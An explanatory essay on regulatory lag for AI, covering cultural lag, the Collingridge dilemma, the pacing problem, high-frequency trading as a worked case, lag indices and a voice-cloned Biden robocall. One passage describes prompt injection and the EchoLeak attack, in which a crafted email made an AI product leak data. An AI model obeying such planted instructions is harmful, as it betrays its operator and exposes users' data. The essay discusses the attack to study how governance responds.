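# How Long Enforceable Rules Take to Follow New AI Capabilities

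## The idea that law trails technology

By 1870 about 3.5 million men in the United States worked in factories, mines, transport and trade, many of them beside machines that could maim or kill. No state had a workers' compensation law in force before 1910. Those forty years are an example of regulatory lag, the time between when a technology becomes feasible, or first does harm, and when an enforceable rule covers it. For artificial intelligence, how much time passes between the day a system can first do something, such as fake a real person's voice or rank job applicants, and the day a court or public authority can penalize someone for the harm?

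The belief that law trails technology is much older than AI. People who apply it to AI usually draw on one of three accounts: the sociologist William F. Ogburn's "cultural lag" (1922), David Collingridge's dilemma of control (1980), and what legal scholars call the "pacing problem". Writers often cite the three together, but the claims differ, and only parts of them can be measured.

### Cultural lag

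Ogburn distinguished material culture (tools, factories, buildings) from adaptive culture, the laws, customs and institutions by which people adjust to material conditions. He argued that material conditions usually change first, and that adaptive culture follows after an interval in which old rules fit the new conditions badly. He thought a society could in principle adapt in advance, but that this would take a very high degree of planning and control.

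Workers' compensation was his test case. When people worked with hand tools, there were few accidents, and the common law of negligence worked tolerably well. It required an injured worker to show that the employer was at fault. Machine industry caused many more accidents. From about 1840, the courts also developed defenses that protected employers. A worker who took a job accepted its ordinary risks, and the employer owed nothing if the victim or a fellow worker had been careless. Legislatures later softened these rules, but not enough. In one New York study of 902 accidents, 44 percent of the injured received nothing, not even medical expenses.

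Ogburn could date the end of the lag fairly well. Five states had compensation acts in force at the start of 1912 and 42 had them by 1921. He settled on 1915, when nearly all the heavily industrial states had one. The start was harder to date because he had no statistics of early industrial accidents, so he looked at iron and coal output, railroad mileage and the size of the workforce. He also applied a recent death rate of roughly one per thousand workers a year to the 3.5 million men of 1870, which gave about 3,500 deaths, and he thought this ample reason for a compensation law. He put the start somewhere between 1850 and 1870 and the lag at about half a century.

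The interval ends when a statute came into force, a date anyone can look up. Its start, the point at which accidents became numerous enough to call for a statute, is an opinion about when the law ought to have changed. Readers who would have acted at 1,000 deaths a year, or waited for 10,000, would get different lags from the same figures. Ogburn conceded that when change is gradual, the ends of a lag are somewhat indeterminate. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the concept, attributes the concept's long popularity to this mixture of fact and opinion, which looked like objective measurement and let social scientists take sides on social questions while appearing impartial.

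Ogburn's remarks on the causes of the delay hold up better. Germany had a compensation scheme by 1884, so American legislators already had access to the idea. He pointed to mundane obstacles, such as the fact that most state legislatures met only every second year. He also saw a political obstacle, since only one class needed the law but representatives of the whole society had to pass it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

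Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described a dilemma that makes it hard to fix late law by legislating sooner. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his statement of it. Early on, a technology is still easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it (the information problem). Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", because people and firms have come to depend on the technology (the power problem).

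*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life, and that this same process entrenches it. Generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, has followed this pattern. According to scholarship reviewed in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), many of its risks became apparent only after the systems were in wide use.

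Early rules can also rely on the wrong measure. Some current rules use the amount of computing that went into training a model to decide which developers must manage its risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that this threshold may stop working well, since developers can now improve a model's abilities after training by using more computing while it answers. A legislature that quickly wrote the training threshold into law would have a short lag, but it might need to amend the rule.

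Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct cheaply, rather than bans on whatever governments cannot predict. He favored keeping several technical options open and building systems from many small units instead of a few huge ones. Genus and Stirling complain that the literature cites the dilemma far more often than it engages with this part of his work.

The dilemma is a reason for caution when interpreting measurements of lag. Some of the time before a rule is made goes into finding out what the rule should be about, so a lag of zero would not be ideal. The dilemma does not predict how many years pass before control becomes difficult, or specify when "enough is known" or when a technology is "entrenched."

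### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined the pacing problem in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018): "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". The term was earlier the subtitle of a book by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. As the main title suggests, this is a bolder claim than Ogburn's. Ogburn held that law arrives late, while the pacing problem is the claim that the gap is also widening, because technology is accelerating while legal institutions stand still or slow down.

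Marchant argues that legislators write statutes as if circumstances will not change. In 1990 the US Congress set a series of increasingly strict duties for states that missed the national limit on ozone pollution. It tied those duties to the limit then in force, even though the law required the environmental regulator to review that limit every five years. When the regulator changed the limit in 1997, the duties no longer matched it, and years of litigation and revision followed. Marchant also argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves become slower. The *International AI Safety Report* says that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

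The idea that law trails technology compares two speeds, and researchers have measured part of this. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how long the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, took to issue safety standards. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reports that standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years, and more than seven years on average. The magazine Safety+Health, drawing on GAO's figures, gives an average of 70 months for the 1980s and 118 months for the 1990s.

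That looks like the slowdown Marchant describes, but OSHA may be a poor guide to the rest of government, since GAO's interviewees blamed, among other things, the rigorous standard by which courts review OSHA's rules. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) examined the rules that the US Department of the Interior proposed and issued under the usual public-comment procedure from 1950 to 1990, comparing the years up to 1975 with the years after, when legal scholars say procedural burdens began to "ossify" rulemaking. They concluded that evidence of a serious or widespread problem was mixed at best, and that agencies could still issue large numbers of rules relatively quickly. Richard Pierce, an administrative law scholar, replied in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that people who know the agencies well regard the delays as a source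 of many serious problems. They disagree partly about how much delay is too much, which data can't settle. The Yackees have since surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states, and in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025) they again report that agencies issue numerous rules.

All these figures are limited as measures of the lag behind AI because they count only from when an agency takes up a rule. They leave out the years when the technology existed but no official was working on it, and those years may be the longer part of the lag. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI that acts through robots and other machines, proposes tracking "reporting latency" and "institutional response time" separately. That would capture some of the missing years, but so far it is a proposal without data.

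Some lawyers dispute the idea that law trails technology, arguing that existing law often covers a new technology from its first day. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that law must not chase technology, however fast it changes.

### Lag and delay

Sometimes a working technology has to wait for the law. *Regulatory lags for New Technology* (2013), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, distinguishes regulatory delay, the time a feasible technology waits for a regulator or legislature to permit it, from regulatory lag, the time between a technology becoming feasible and the rule that reacts to it. A new drug faces delay because its maker may not sell it until a regulator approves it, while most software faces lag because anyone may release it and any rules come afterwards.

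Whether the law delays a technology or lags behind it depends on the use as much as on the technology. A company needs permission before it sells a program as a device for diagnosing cancer, but usually not before it offers much the same program as a general chatbot that will discuss a lump when asked. Delay withholds benefits from people who could have had them, while lag leaves people exposed to harm without a remedy.

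Gwern found that nearly all the research on timing dealt with heavily regulated industries such as insurance and utilities, and that few people had compiled data on how long new technologies go unregulated. His own rough estimates for a handful of older technologies ranged from years to decades.

### How a rule comes to bind

A legislature's vote often comes some time before anyone can be penalized, though newspapers tend to report that day that a government "has banned" something. A bill is a proposal, and its enactment date is the day the binding text is finally adopted. A grace period often follows to let firms prepare. It ends on the application date, when the duties begin to bind. The enforcement date, which may be the same day or later, is when an authority or court can start imposing penalties or orders. The first action, meaning the first penalty, order, conviction or judgment, can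 come years after that. The gaps between these dates depend a good deal on the kind of rule.

A US federal bill becomes law when the House and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto. The statute takes effect immediately unless it specifies another date. But many statutes leave the details to an agency, which must complete a second process before firms know what they have to do.

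That second process produces agency rules, which bind people just as statutes do. Yackee and Yackee cite estimates that more than 90 percent of modern American laws are agency rules. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, invites public comments, and then issues a final rule. According to an OSHA flowchart, staff must also update their analyses of the risk, the technical feasibility of compliance and the economic effects, and then send the draft to the White House budget office for clearance before the final rule can appear. Anyone the rule harms has 60 days after publication to ask a court to review it. OSHA may issue emergency temporary standards for urgent hazards, but GAO found in 2012 that it had issued none since 1983, because it struggled to assemble the evidence the statute requires.

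State laws can move faster. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect about three months later, on January 1, 2026, according to eTrade for all, a development partnership led by the UN's trade body. According to the same source, more than 28 states had some AI-related law by the end of 2025, while Congress had passed no comprehensive one.

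In the European Union, the European Commission proposes a regulation, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, amend it and agree on a text. A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive, the EU's other main kind of law, needs national legislation first. A regulation enters into force soon after publication, but this can have little immediate effect, because the text may postpone most of the duties for months or years and set different dates for different duties. Legislators can also change those dates later. eTrade for all describes a 16-month delay to part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and reads it as a sign that regulators were less ready than the Act's drafters had expected. Any measurement of the lag based on the original application date for that part would need to be corrected.

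### Soft law

Governments and companies also produce many guidelines, technical standards and voluntary commitments that look like regulation but no authority can directly enforce. These are usually called soft law. For example, a firm that ignores the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, breaks no law.

Soft law can be adopted faster than binding rules. Companies can sign a pledge within weeks of a new capability, and Marchant lists supervised self-regulation among the possible remedies for the pacing problem because it avoids the formalities of rulemaking. The usual objections are that the public has little say in it and that nobody is held accountable for a breach. Counting pledges as rules would also distort measurements of lag, because almost every lag would shrink to the time it takes to announce a pledge, whether or not anyone's conduct changed.

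Promises, voluntary standards and guidance sometimes overlap with enforceable rules. A company that breaks a public promise about safety may face a case for deceiving its customers. A voluntary standard becomes compulsory when a statute requires firms to follow it, and an agency may issue guidance on how it will apply an existing law. In each case the penalty comes from the binding law, so the relevant date is the date of that law.

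## Choosing where the interval starts and ends

Regulatory lag is the time between two dates. One person can put the lag for a technology at a month and another at ten years, and both can be right, because they chose different start and end dates.

### Where the clock starts

The capability date is the day someone first shows in public that a system can do a particular task. Counting from this date usually gives the longest lag, which measures how much warning lawmakers had. The spread date is the day from which ordinary people or firms could readily use the capability. A technique that works in one laboratory exposes almost nobody to harm, so the spread date is the better start for measuring how long the public went without protection. The harm date is the day of the first documented injury. It usually gives the shortest lag, and it suits people who think governments should wait for evidence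 of damage before they legislate.

All of these dates are less exact than they sound. In a prompt injection, for example, an AI system follows instructions that someone has planted in text it reads, instead of its operator's instructions. *Quantifying the Governance Lag* (Wedd, 2026) traces the first documentation of this weakness to a September 2022 paper. It dates EchoLeak, the first documented attack of this kind on a product in use that needed no click from the victim, to January 2025, 28 months later. The attacker could extract data just by sending a crafted email. A strict reader might reject even the later date as a harm date until a victim is identified.

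The choice of start date also depends on who must have known about the weakness. Wedd points out that companies usually discover a weakness months before anyone publishes it, so a lag measured from a public document understates how long the weakness existed. That is a fair objection if the aim is to measure exposure, but a public date is the right one for judging governments, because a legislature can't act on a company's secret.

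Some harms have no obvious first day. Shaoshan Liu, in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, describes a warehouse where robots take over moving the goods while people still pick, pack and check them, so nobody loses a job on a particular date. Employment statistics record whether people have jobs but generally not changes in what those jobs consist of, so the damage may first appear as shorter hours or pressure on wages. Liu suggests choosing a threshold in advance, such as starting a review once the robots' operating hours have risen by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks have fallen by more than 10 percent. Liu offers these numbers only as an illustration. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but analysts who agreed on one would arrive at the same date.

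### High-frequency trading

High-frequency trading is a useful case because its possible starting dates are more than a decade apart. Firms use computers to place, cancel and fill many orders within thousandths or millionths of a second. They earn little on each trade. *Trading at the Speed of Light* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2011) puts the average net profit in US shares at about a tenth of a cent per share.

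Gwern's *Regulatory lags for New Technology* dates high-frequency trading to 1998. On December 8 of that year, according to the SEC Historical Society, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, released its rules for electronic trading venues that compete with the traditional exchanges. Kumar and colleagues also say that high-frequency trading took off after those rules. 1998 is a reasonable convention, but nobody demonstrated anything decisive that year. The first electronic trading systems had appeared in the 1980s, and in the early 2000s a "high-frequency" trade still took several seconds on average. Traflet and Gruver (2015) credit the rise of high-frequency trading to a series of changes in how exchanges worked, including the switch to quoting prices in decimals and the decline of the specialists who used to manage trading on the floor.

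It is also hard to date the start of something that nobody has clearly defined. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a request for public comment, described the term "high-frequency trading" as "not yet clearly defined". More than four years later, the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) reported that the term still had no legal definition.

Gwern's spread date is 2005, when a marginal activity began to grow quickly. The SEC's figures fit that date. In January 2005 the New York Stock Exchange took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute a small order, and by October 2009 it took 0.7 seconds. Between those years, daily trades in its listed stocks rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million. Other years are also defensible, since the exchange traded mostly by hand until October 2006, while its rival NASDAQ had been highly automated since about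 2000 or earlier. "Ordinary firms" is also a poor description of the users, since Kumar and colleagues found that around 20 firms dominated the business. For a technology like this, the share of the market it affects is a better measure of spread than the number of users.

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points in several minutes and quickly recovered. This "flash crash" is usually used as the harm date, although the official investigation found that high-frequency trading had not caused the crash and may only have made it worse. It was also not the first accident in automated trading. The SEC noted later that year that trading errors occurred "with some regularity". Critics also accuse some fast traders of detecting large orders from institutional investors and buying ahead of them. This would cost the investors a little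 on many trades, and the harm would have no identifiable start date.

On June 10, 2010, the SEC approved new rules requiring exchanges to pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock whose price had moved by 10 percent or more in the previous five minutes (SEC, 2010). The lag to that approval is 35 days from the crash, about 5 years from 2005, and about 12 years from 1998, or eleven and a half years from December 8, 1998.

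The 35 days mostly measure how fast the SEC could react to an emergency. The 12 years include a long period when high-frequency trading was rare (under 10 percent of US share trades around 2000, according to Kumar and colleagues), and it seems harsh to count all of that against the regulator. Five years is probably the best single estimate of how long investors were exposed, although it relies on the least exact starting date.

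### Where the clock stops

The end of the interval is easy to choose for the trading halts, because the exchanges could begin using them the day after approval. With most rules, the dates of enactment, application, enforcement and the first action are further apart. The SEC's next measure, the market access rule, is more typical. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no automatic check. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, which would put $720 million of unwanted orders into the market in two minutes. The rule required brokers to check orders before they reached the exchange.

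The commissioners voted for the SEC's market access rule on November 3, 2010, according to the law firm Cadwalader in *The SEC Publishes Final Rule Regulating Access to Securities Markets*. The rule's effective date was January 14, 2011, but brokers did not have to comply until July 14. A researcher who ended the interval at the effective date would therefore measure an interval six months too short. The SEC later gave brokers until November 30, 2011 to meet some of the requirements, so the rule has two application dates. Each requirement's enforcement date is the same as its application date, because the SEC could already penalize brokers who broke its rules.

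The first action came on October 16, 2013, when the SEC (2013) announced that the brokerage Knight Capital would pay $12 million. In late July 2012, the firm had made a mistake installing new software. In the first 45 minutes of trading on August 1, its system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The penalty came 825 days after the main application date, but Knight's accident didn't happen until day 384, and the SEC took the other 441 days to investigate and settle. A late first action may mean that the authority is slow or that firms have mostly been obeying the rule. The date of the action is exact, but it is of little use for judging enforcement unless one also knows when the violation happened.

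The interval could end even later, when the rule has worked. Failure-First, the project behind Wedd's paper, once proposed a final stage called "efficacy", which a rule reaches when it has caused a statistically significant fall in the harm. That is arguably what the public wants from regulation. Measuring it would require counts of the harm before and after the rule and a way to exclude other causes, but few AI harms have reliable counts.

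The European Commission released a draft of the European Union's own rules on algorithmic trading in October 2011, and the Parliament and Council adopted them in *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), known as MiFID II, on May 15, 2014. The directive ended a licensing exemption for high-frequency firms that trade only with their own money. Its title on *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms* also requires high-frequency firms to keep a time-sequenced record of every order, including cancelled ones. Citibank's *Step Change* recounts that in June 2016 legislators postponed the directive's application by a year, to January 3, 2018.

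The table gives the lag for each combination of start and end, taking the middle of 2005 as the spread date.

| End of the interval | From December 8, 1998 (capability) | From mid-2005 (spread) | From May 6, 2010 (harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trading halts approved, June 10, 2010 | 11.5 years | 4.9 years | 35 days |
| US market access rule adopted, November 3, 2010 | 11.9 years | 5.3 years | 181 days |
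| US market access rule applies, July 14, 2011 | 12.6 years | 6.0 years | 434 days |
| First penalty under that rule, October 16, 2013 | 14.9 years | 8.3 years | 3.4 years |
| EU directive adopted, May 15, 2014 | 15.4 years | 8.9 years | 4.0 years |
| EU directive applies, January 3, 2018 | 19.1 years | 12.5 years | 7.7 years |

The longest of these lags is about 200 times the shortest.

### The stages in between

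A single total does not show where the time went. It helps to split the lag into five stages. Let $t_0$ be the chosen start, $t_1$ the date when an authority with power to act takes up the problem, $t_2$ the date when it publishes a proposal, $t_3$ the enactment date, $t_4$ the enforcement date and $t_5$ the first action. Then

$$\text{lag} = (t_1 - t_0) + (t_2 - t_1) + (t_3 - t_2) + (t_4 - t_3) + (t_5 - t_4) = t_5 - t_0$$

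The lag's terms are, in order, recognition, proposal, passage, grace period and first action. A lag that ends when enforcement becomes possible excludes the last term. If a law's duties begin before anyone can enforce them, the grace period ends at the application date, and the wait from then until enforcement becomes possible is a separate term.

The total depends only on the first and last dates, so a mistake about when an agency recognized a problem moves time from one stage to another without changing the total. An error in the starting date, $t_0$, changes the total by the same amount, and $t_0$ is usually the least certain of the six dates.

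For the market access rule, counting from mid-2005, recognition and proposal together took about 4.6 years, passage took 281 days, the grace period 253 days and the first action 825 days. Recognition is hard to separate from proposal, but it probably came in 2009 or earlier, because in January 2010 the SEC was reviewing whether its rules had kept up with trading technology, and that review had already led to other proposals.

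The result changes if the interval starts at the flash crash. The SEC published its proposal on January 26, 2010, 100 days before the crash, so recognition and proposal together count as −100 days. The stages still add up to the full interval: −100 + 281 + 253 + 825 = 1,259 days, or 3.4 years. A negative stage means that an authority had begun work before the injury that later became the standard starting point.

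Recognition is slow when officials can't see what is happening. The SEC found that estimates of high-frequency trading's share of the market varied widely, partly because people defined it differently. A warning from one authority may also fail to persuade the authority that has the power to act. According to a Reuters article that Gwern quotes, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago had been pressing the SEC about fast trading for more than two years before the SEC took a closer look at some of the issues. For AI, Wedd blames slow recognition on developers' control over access to their systems and the lack of a compulsory, standardized scheme for reporting incidents. Drug companies, by contrast, must report side effects to regulators.

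A proposal needs a definition of what it covers as well as evidence. The Congressional Research Service describes an objection that any usable definition of high-frequency trading would depend on arbitrary thresholds and on data very complicated to collect. In June 2014 the head of the SEC was still asking staff to draft a rule against disruptive short-term trading. The market access rule didn't need to define high-frequency trading because it covers a broker's orders whether they are fast or slow. Drafters of AI rules can sometimes avoid defining a kind of model by regulating a use or an outcome.

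How long a rule takes to pass depends on how many people have to agree and how much they stand to lose. The SEC received 47 comment letters on the market access rule, and nearly all supported its general aim. MiFID II, a much broader law on investment services in general, took about 31 months from draft to adoption. Norton Rose Fulbright's *High frequency and algorithmic trading obligations* (2014) describes "intense political debate" over the proposals. *Market-making obligations and algorithmic trading systems* (2011), a review for the UK Government's Foresight Project, examined the October 2011 draft, which would have required certain trading programs to keep offering competitive prices whatever the state of the market. A committee of the European Parliament wanted traders to leave every order open for at least half a second. According to press reports that Gwern collected, exchanges and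 their lobbyists met British members of the Parliament at least 49 times while the law was under discussion. The Parliament, the Commission and the national governments then had to reconcile three versions of the law.

Firms need a grace period to build and test what the rule requires, and the SEC extended part of its deadline for that reason. Sometimes the government needs the time too. Citibank attributes the one-year postponement of MiFID II partly to the many detailed rules officials still had to finish.

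The trading halts of June 2010 went through all this in 35 days because most of the work was already done. The exchanges had a mechanism for stopping the whole market, although it was not triggered on May 6 because it required a 10 percent fall in the Dow, which fell at most 9.16 percent that day. The exchanges proposed the new halts themselves, and the SEC accelerated its approval. The first version was also a six-month trial on a limited list of stocks.

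### Which country, and how much of the harm

The length of an interval also depends on which jurisdictions' rules count. Ending it at the first enforceable rule anywhere in the world is easy to apply, but it produces a misleading trend in which governments appear to speed up over time because more of them have started legislating. Every additional country or US state that legislates on a subject is another chance for an early rule, so the first rule will tend to arrive sooner even if no individual legislature has become faster.

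Another option is to follow a single country. This answers the question a victim or a firm there would ask, but the answer may not apply to other countries. By the time of Gwern's notes in June 2013, Germany had passed a law on high-frequency trading, while the EU directive was still being negotiated and Congress had passed nothing. Gwern dismissed the German law as irrelevant because the business was concentrated in New York and London.

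That objection suggests a third choice, the date when rules cover most of the people or activity concerned. Ogburn chose such a date, 1915, for workers' compensation. For high-frequency trading, one could weight coverage by volume. A consultancy cited by Kumar and colleagues estimated that in 2010 such trading made up 56 percent of share trading by value in the United States and 38 percent in Europe, so no European rule alone could have covered most of it. AI services also cross borders. A model may come from one country, run on computers in another and cause harm in a third. Liu would base reporting duties for AI-driven machines mainly on where a firm uses them. The place of use also seems the natural choice for measuring lag, because people are exposed there.

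Partial rules are harder to deal with. The trading halts at first covered only the S&P 500. On September 10, 2010, the SEC (2010) extended them to the Russell 1000, a longer list of large companies, and to certain exchange-traded funds. According to the Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC Approves New Circuit Breakers to Control Market Volatility*, the exchanges were due to replace the halts by February 2013 with a system that keeps trades within a band around the recent average price. A legal commentator quoted by Gwern complained that trading might stop in a stock but continue in a derivative based on it. None of these measures addressed traders who detect a large investor's order and buy ahead of it. Gwern judged in 2013 that the SEC's early changes had done little about high-frequency trading and that significant regulation was still years away.

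So one person can report a lag of 35 days from the same record that another reports as an unfinished case. They can settle this by defining the harm before they look for the rule. For example, an enforceable rule on sudden collapses in the price of a large company's shares existed by June 2010. If the harm is instead trading ahead of other people's large orders, existing law already prohibited it when it involved a breach of duty or stolen information, but the SEC was still investigating the other forms and considering new rules in 2014.

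AI rules need the same care, because a document may mention a risk without requiring anyone to act on it. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored 21 AI governance documents on how fully each addressed 29 kinds of risk. The average score was 0.64 out of 3. When the scores were grouped into eight broad areas of risk, nearly nine in ten pairings of a document with an area had either nothing on the risk or only language that required no action. The scores are one rater's judgments, and a low average is partly to be expected because few laws set out to cover every risk. They are still a good reason to check what a document requires before recording a date.

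### Two published schemes

Wedd's Governance Lag Index is the closest thing to a ready-made standard for these choices. It records four dates for each way that an AI system can fail. T_doc is when someone first documents the failure, T_framework is when a non-binding guideline addresses it, T_enact is when a legislature passes a law, and T_enforce is when an authority can impose fines or halt deployment. The index is the sum of the three gaps:

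$$\text{GLI} = (T_{\text{framework}} - T_{\text{doc}}) + (T_{\text{enact}} - T_{\text{framework}}) + (T_{\text{enforce}} - T_{\text{enact}})$$

The middle dates cancel here too, and the index reduces to $T_{\text{enforce}} - T_{\text{doc}}$, so a government can't improve its score by publishing a guideline early. The end point is sound because it matches the enforcement date, but in most of the recorded cases no authority has reached it yet.

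The start is less settled. Wedd defines T_doc as the first documentation in a peer-reviewed publication or a standard vulnerability database, but takes the date for prompt injection from a preprint. Failure-First's *How long does it take for a government to respond* accepts a blog post. A looser standard makes the start earlier and the lag longer. T_doc is nearer to a capability date than to a harm date under either standard, because researchers often document a weakness before anyone has exploited it. Wedd's comparison with aviation instead measures the lag from harm to first action, from the first fatal Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018 to the worldwide grounding in March 2019. Comparing that lag with the time since a paper on prompt injection makes AI regulation look slower than a like-for-like comparison would.

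Failure-First also mixes up some of the end dates. It dates the "enactment" of the EU AI Act's prohibitions, which it treats as covering prompt injection indirectly, to February 2025. The prohibitions began to apply then, but the EU had adopted the Act about eight months earlier, in June 2024. In another entry, the interval ends with a regulator's recall of Waymo's self-driving cars. The regulator already had authority over the cars before the incident, so the recall is a first action, and the lag should have been negative by the index's own definition. Failure-First records a few negative intervals elsewhere, where a general guideline came before the specific attack, but it doubts that such guidelines offered any real protection.

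Liu uses three lags instead of four dates. Observational lag is the time until authorities can reliably see where firms have deployed a technology and how it has changed people's work. Institutional lag runs from a verified signal of trouble to a "substantive" response. Distributive lag runs from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of help for the people affected. The lags can overlap or occur in a different order, so they can't be added up like the stages of a rule.

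Liu's test for a substantive response counts more than enforceable rules. A change in a binding duty qualifies, but so does opening a formal regulatory review, activating a retraining fund or delivering aid. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not. It is unclear whether the SEC's January 2010 request for comment qualifies. It was part of a formal review of the market, and if that counts, the institutional lag ended before the flash crash. But it was also a consultation, and the SEC stressed that it had reached no conclusions. For regulatory lag, opening a review marks at most the end of the recognition stage.

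Liu's scheme is strong because it pairs each interval with a measure of coverage, such as the share of deployments that firms have to report. An authority that can see only a tenth of deployments still has a serious lag, even if it responds to those within a month. The index has no measure of coverage and doesn't record when an authority first noticed the problem. Its first gap ends with a non-binding guideline, but some rules never have one, and the guideline may come from a standards body with no power to act. Adding a recognition date would make it possible to tell a regulator that did not know about a failure from one that knew and did nothing.

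## Laws that already apply when a technology arrives

Someone who clones a voice to trick a grandmother into sending money commits fraud, and a prosecutor doesn't need a statute that mentions AI to bring the case. Discrimination law binds an employer whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. Consumer protection law forbids deceptive selling by any means, and product liability law can make a manufacturer pay when a defective product injures someone. If such laws cover a new tool from its first day, the true lag may be zero, and researchers who measure the lag up to the passage of an "AI law" are using the wrong endpoint.

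Lawyers have long held that existing law can apply to new technology. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns. Bennett Moses (2007) retells the story in *Recurring Dilemmas* and agrees that existing law can often settle a dispute about a new technology without controversy. She also asks why people have complained about lagging law in fields as different as railroads, fertility treatment and the internet, and answers that a technology causes legal trouble when it lets people do something they could not do before. In vitro fertilization did this, unlike the electric can opener. One woman can now carry another woman's genetic child, so a rule that gives custody to the "mother" no longer identifies a single person.

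### What new conduct does to old rules

Bennett Moses distinguishes four legal problems that new technology can create: a need for special rules, uncertainty about existing rules, rules that cover too much or too little, and obsolete rules. Only some of these problems produce a measurable lag.

Regulatory lag in the ordinary sense arises when a new technology needs special rules. For example, nobody had a reason to write safety rules for trains before trains existed.

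Uncertainty arises when lawyers can't tell whether an existing rule covers a new technology. A patient injured by an error in a medical program, for example, may win without proving negligence if the program counts as a product, but has to prove it if the program counts as a service. Injury law applied to medical software from the start, but patients could not know which of these rules applied. Such uncertainty often ends on a definite date. The US federal rules on exchanging evidence before trial were written in the 1930s with paper in mind, and a 1970 amendment explicitly added computer data. Uncertainty is a milder problem than having no rule. A court that settles the question usually treats its answer as what the law meant all along, so people who acted during the doubtful years can still be liable.

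An existing rule that covers too much causes regulatory delay. *Future-Proofing Law* (Chander, 2017) gives the example of delivery robots, which existing rules in some places might have barred from sidewalks. Five US states passed laws in 2017 to let them operate. When a rule covers too little, the result is lag, which can go unnoticed until someone tests the rule. In 1995, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law interpreted the Americans with Disabilities Act as protecting workers whose genes put them at risk of future illness. The Supreme Court later read the Act as covering only present limitations, which seems to exclude most of those workers. A researcher compiling lags in 1996 could reasonably have recorded a lag of zero for genetic discrimination at work, although that figure would probably have been wrong.

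An obsolete rule produces a lag only when people have switched to new conduct that does the same harm. In 1992 Congress passed a law to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tapes. Most copying then moved to the internet, where the law did not provide for payment. This gap has no clear start date because the tapes lost their importance gradually. Other rules become obsolete without leaving anyone unprotected. For example, the contract rule about when a posted letter takes effect matters less now that most people write to each other instantly.

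### Technology-neutral law

Legislators can try to avoid these gaps with technology-neutral law, which regulates an activity or a result without naming the device. In Bennett Moses's example, a law that requires anti-lock brakes favors one device, while a law that requires cars to stop within a certain distance on a wet road treats all existing brakes alike. But the second law would still exclude a future car that had weak brakes and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. A law general enough for every conceivable car would have to read something like "All must act so as to preserve human life", and no manufacturer could work out what to build from that.

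The delivery robot laws went to the other extreme by setting specific weight limits. Virginia's 50-pound limit shut out a 70-pound machine made by a competitor of Starship, the company lobbying for the laws. According to a press report that Chander cites, a Wisconsin legislator arrived at 80 pounds by doubling the weight of Starship's robot. Every model heavier than the limit would need another amendment.

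Bennett Moses recommends making statutes as general as possible while still giving people usable instructions, and leaving the details to an expert agency, which can usually revise them faster than a legislature can. When she wrote, US courts also tended to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so an agency could end uncertainty quickly. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright* in 2024, and an agency's interpretation now settles less than it used to.

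### The New Hampshire robocalls

Congress restricted robocalls, which are automated calls that play a message, long before anyone could clone a voice. On the morning of January 20, 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician replied 76 minutes later with a recording that sounded like President Joe Biden, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the penalty decision of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone services. The magician had used software from Eleven Labs, and the job cost $150. By 7:12 the next evening, a robocall firm had placed 9,581 calls to people in New Hampshire, telling them to "save" their vote for November instead of voting in that Tuesday's primary. The caller ID showed the household number of a former state Democratic chair, who knew nothing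 about it.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (McDermott Will & Emery) restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. In November 2023, the FCC had already asked for public comments on whether that phrase included AI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation*, 2024). It adopted its *Declaratory Ruling* (2024) on February 2, 2024, and released it on February 8, 18 days after the calls. The ruling confirmed that the 1991 restrictions "encompass current AI technologies that generate human voices" (quoted in Inside Global Tech, *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies*, 2024).

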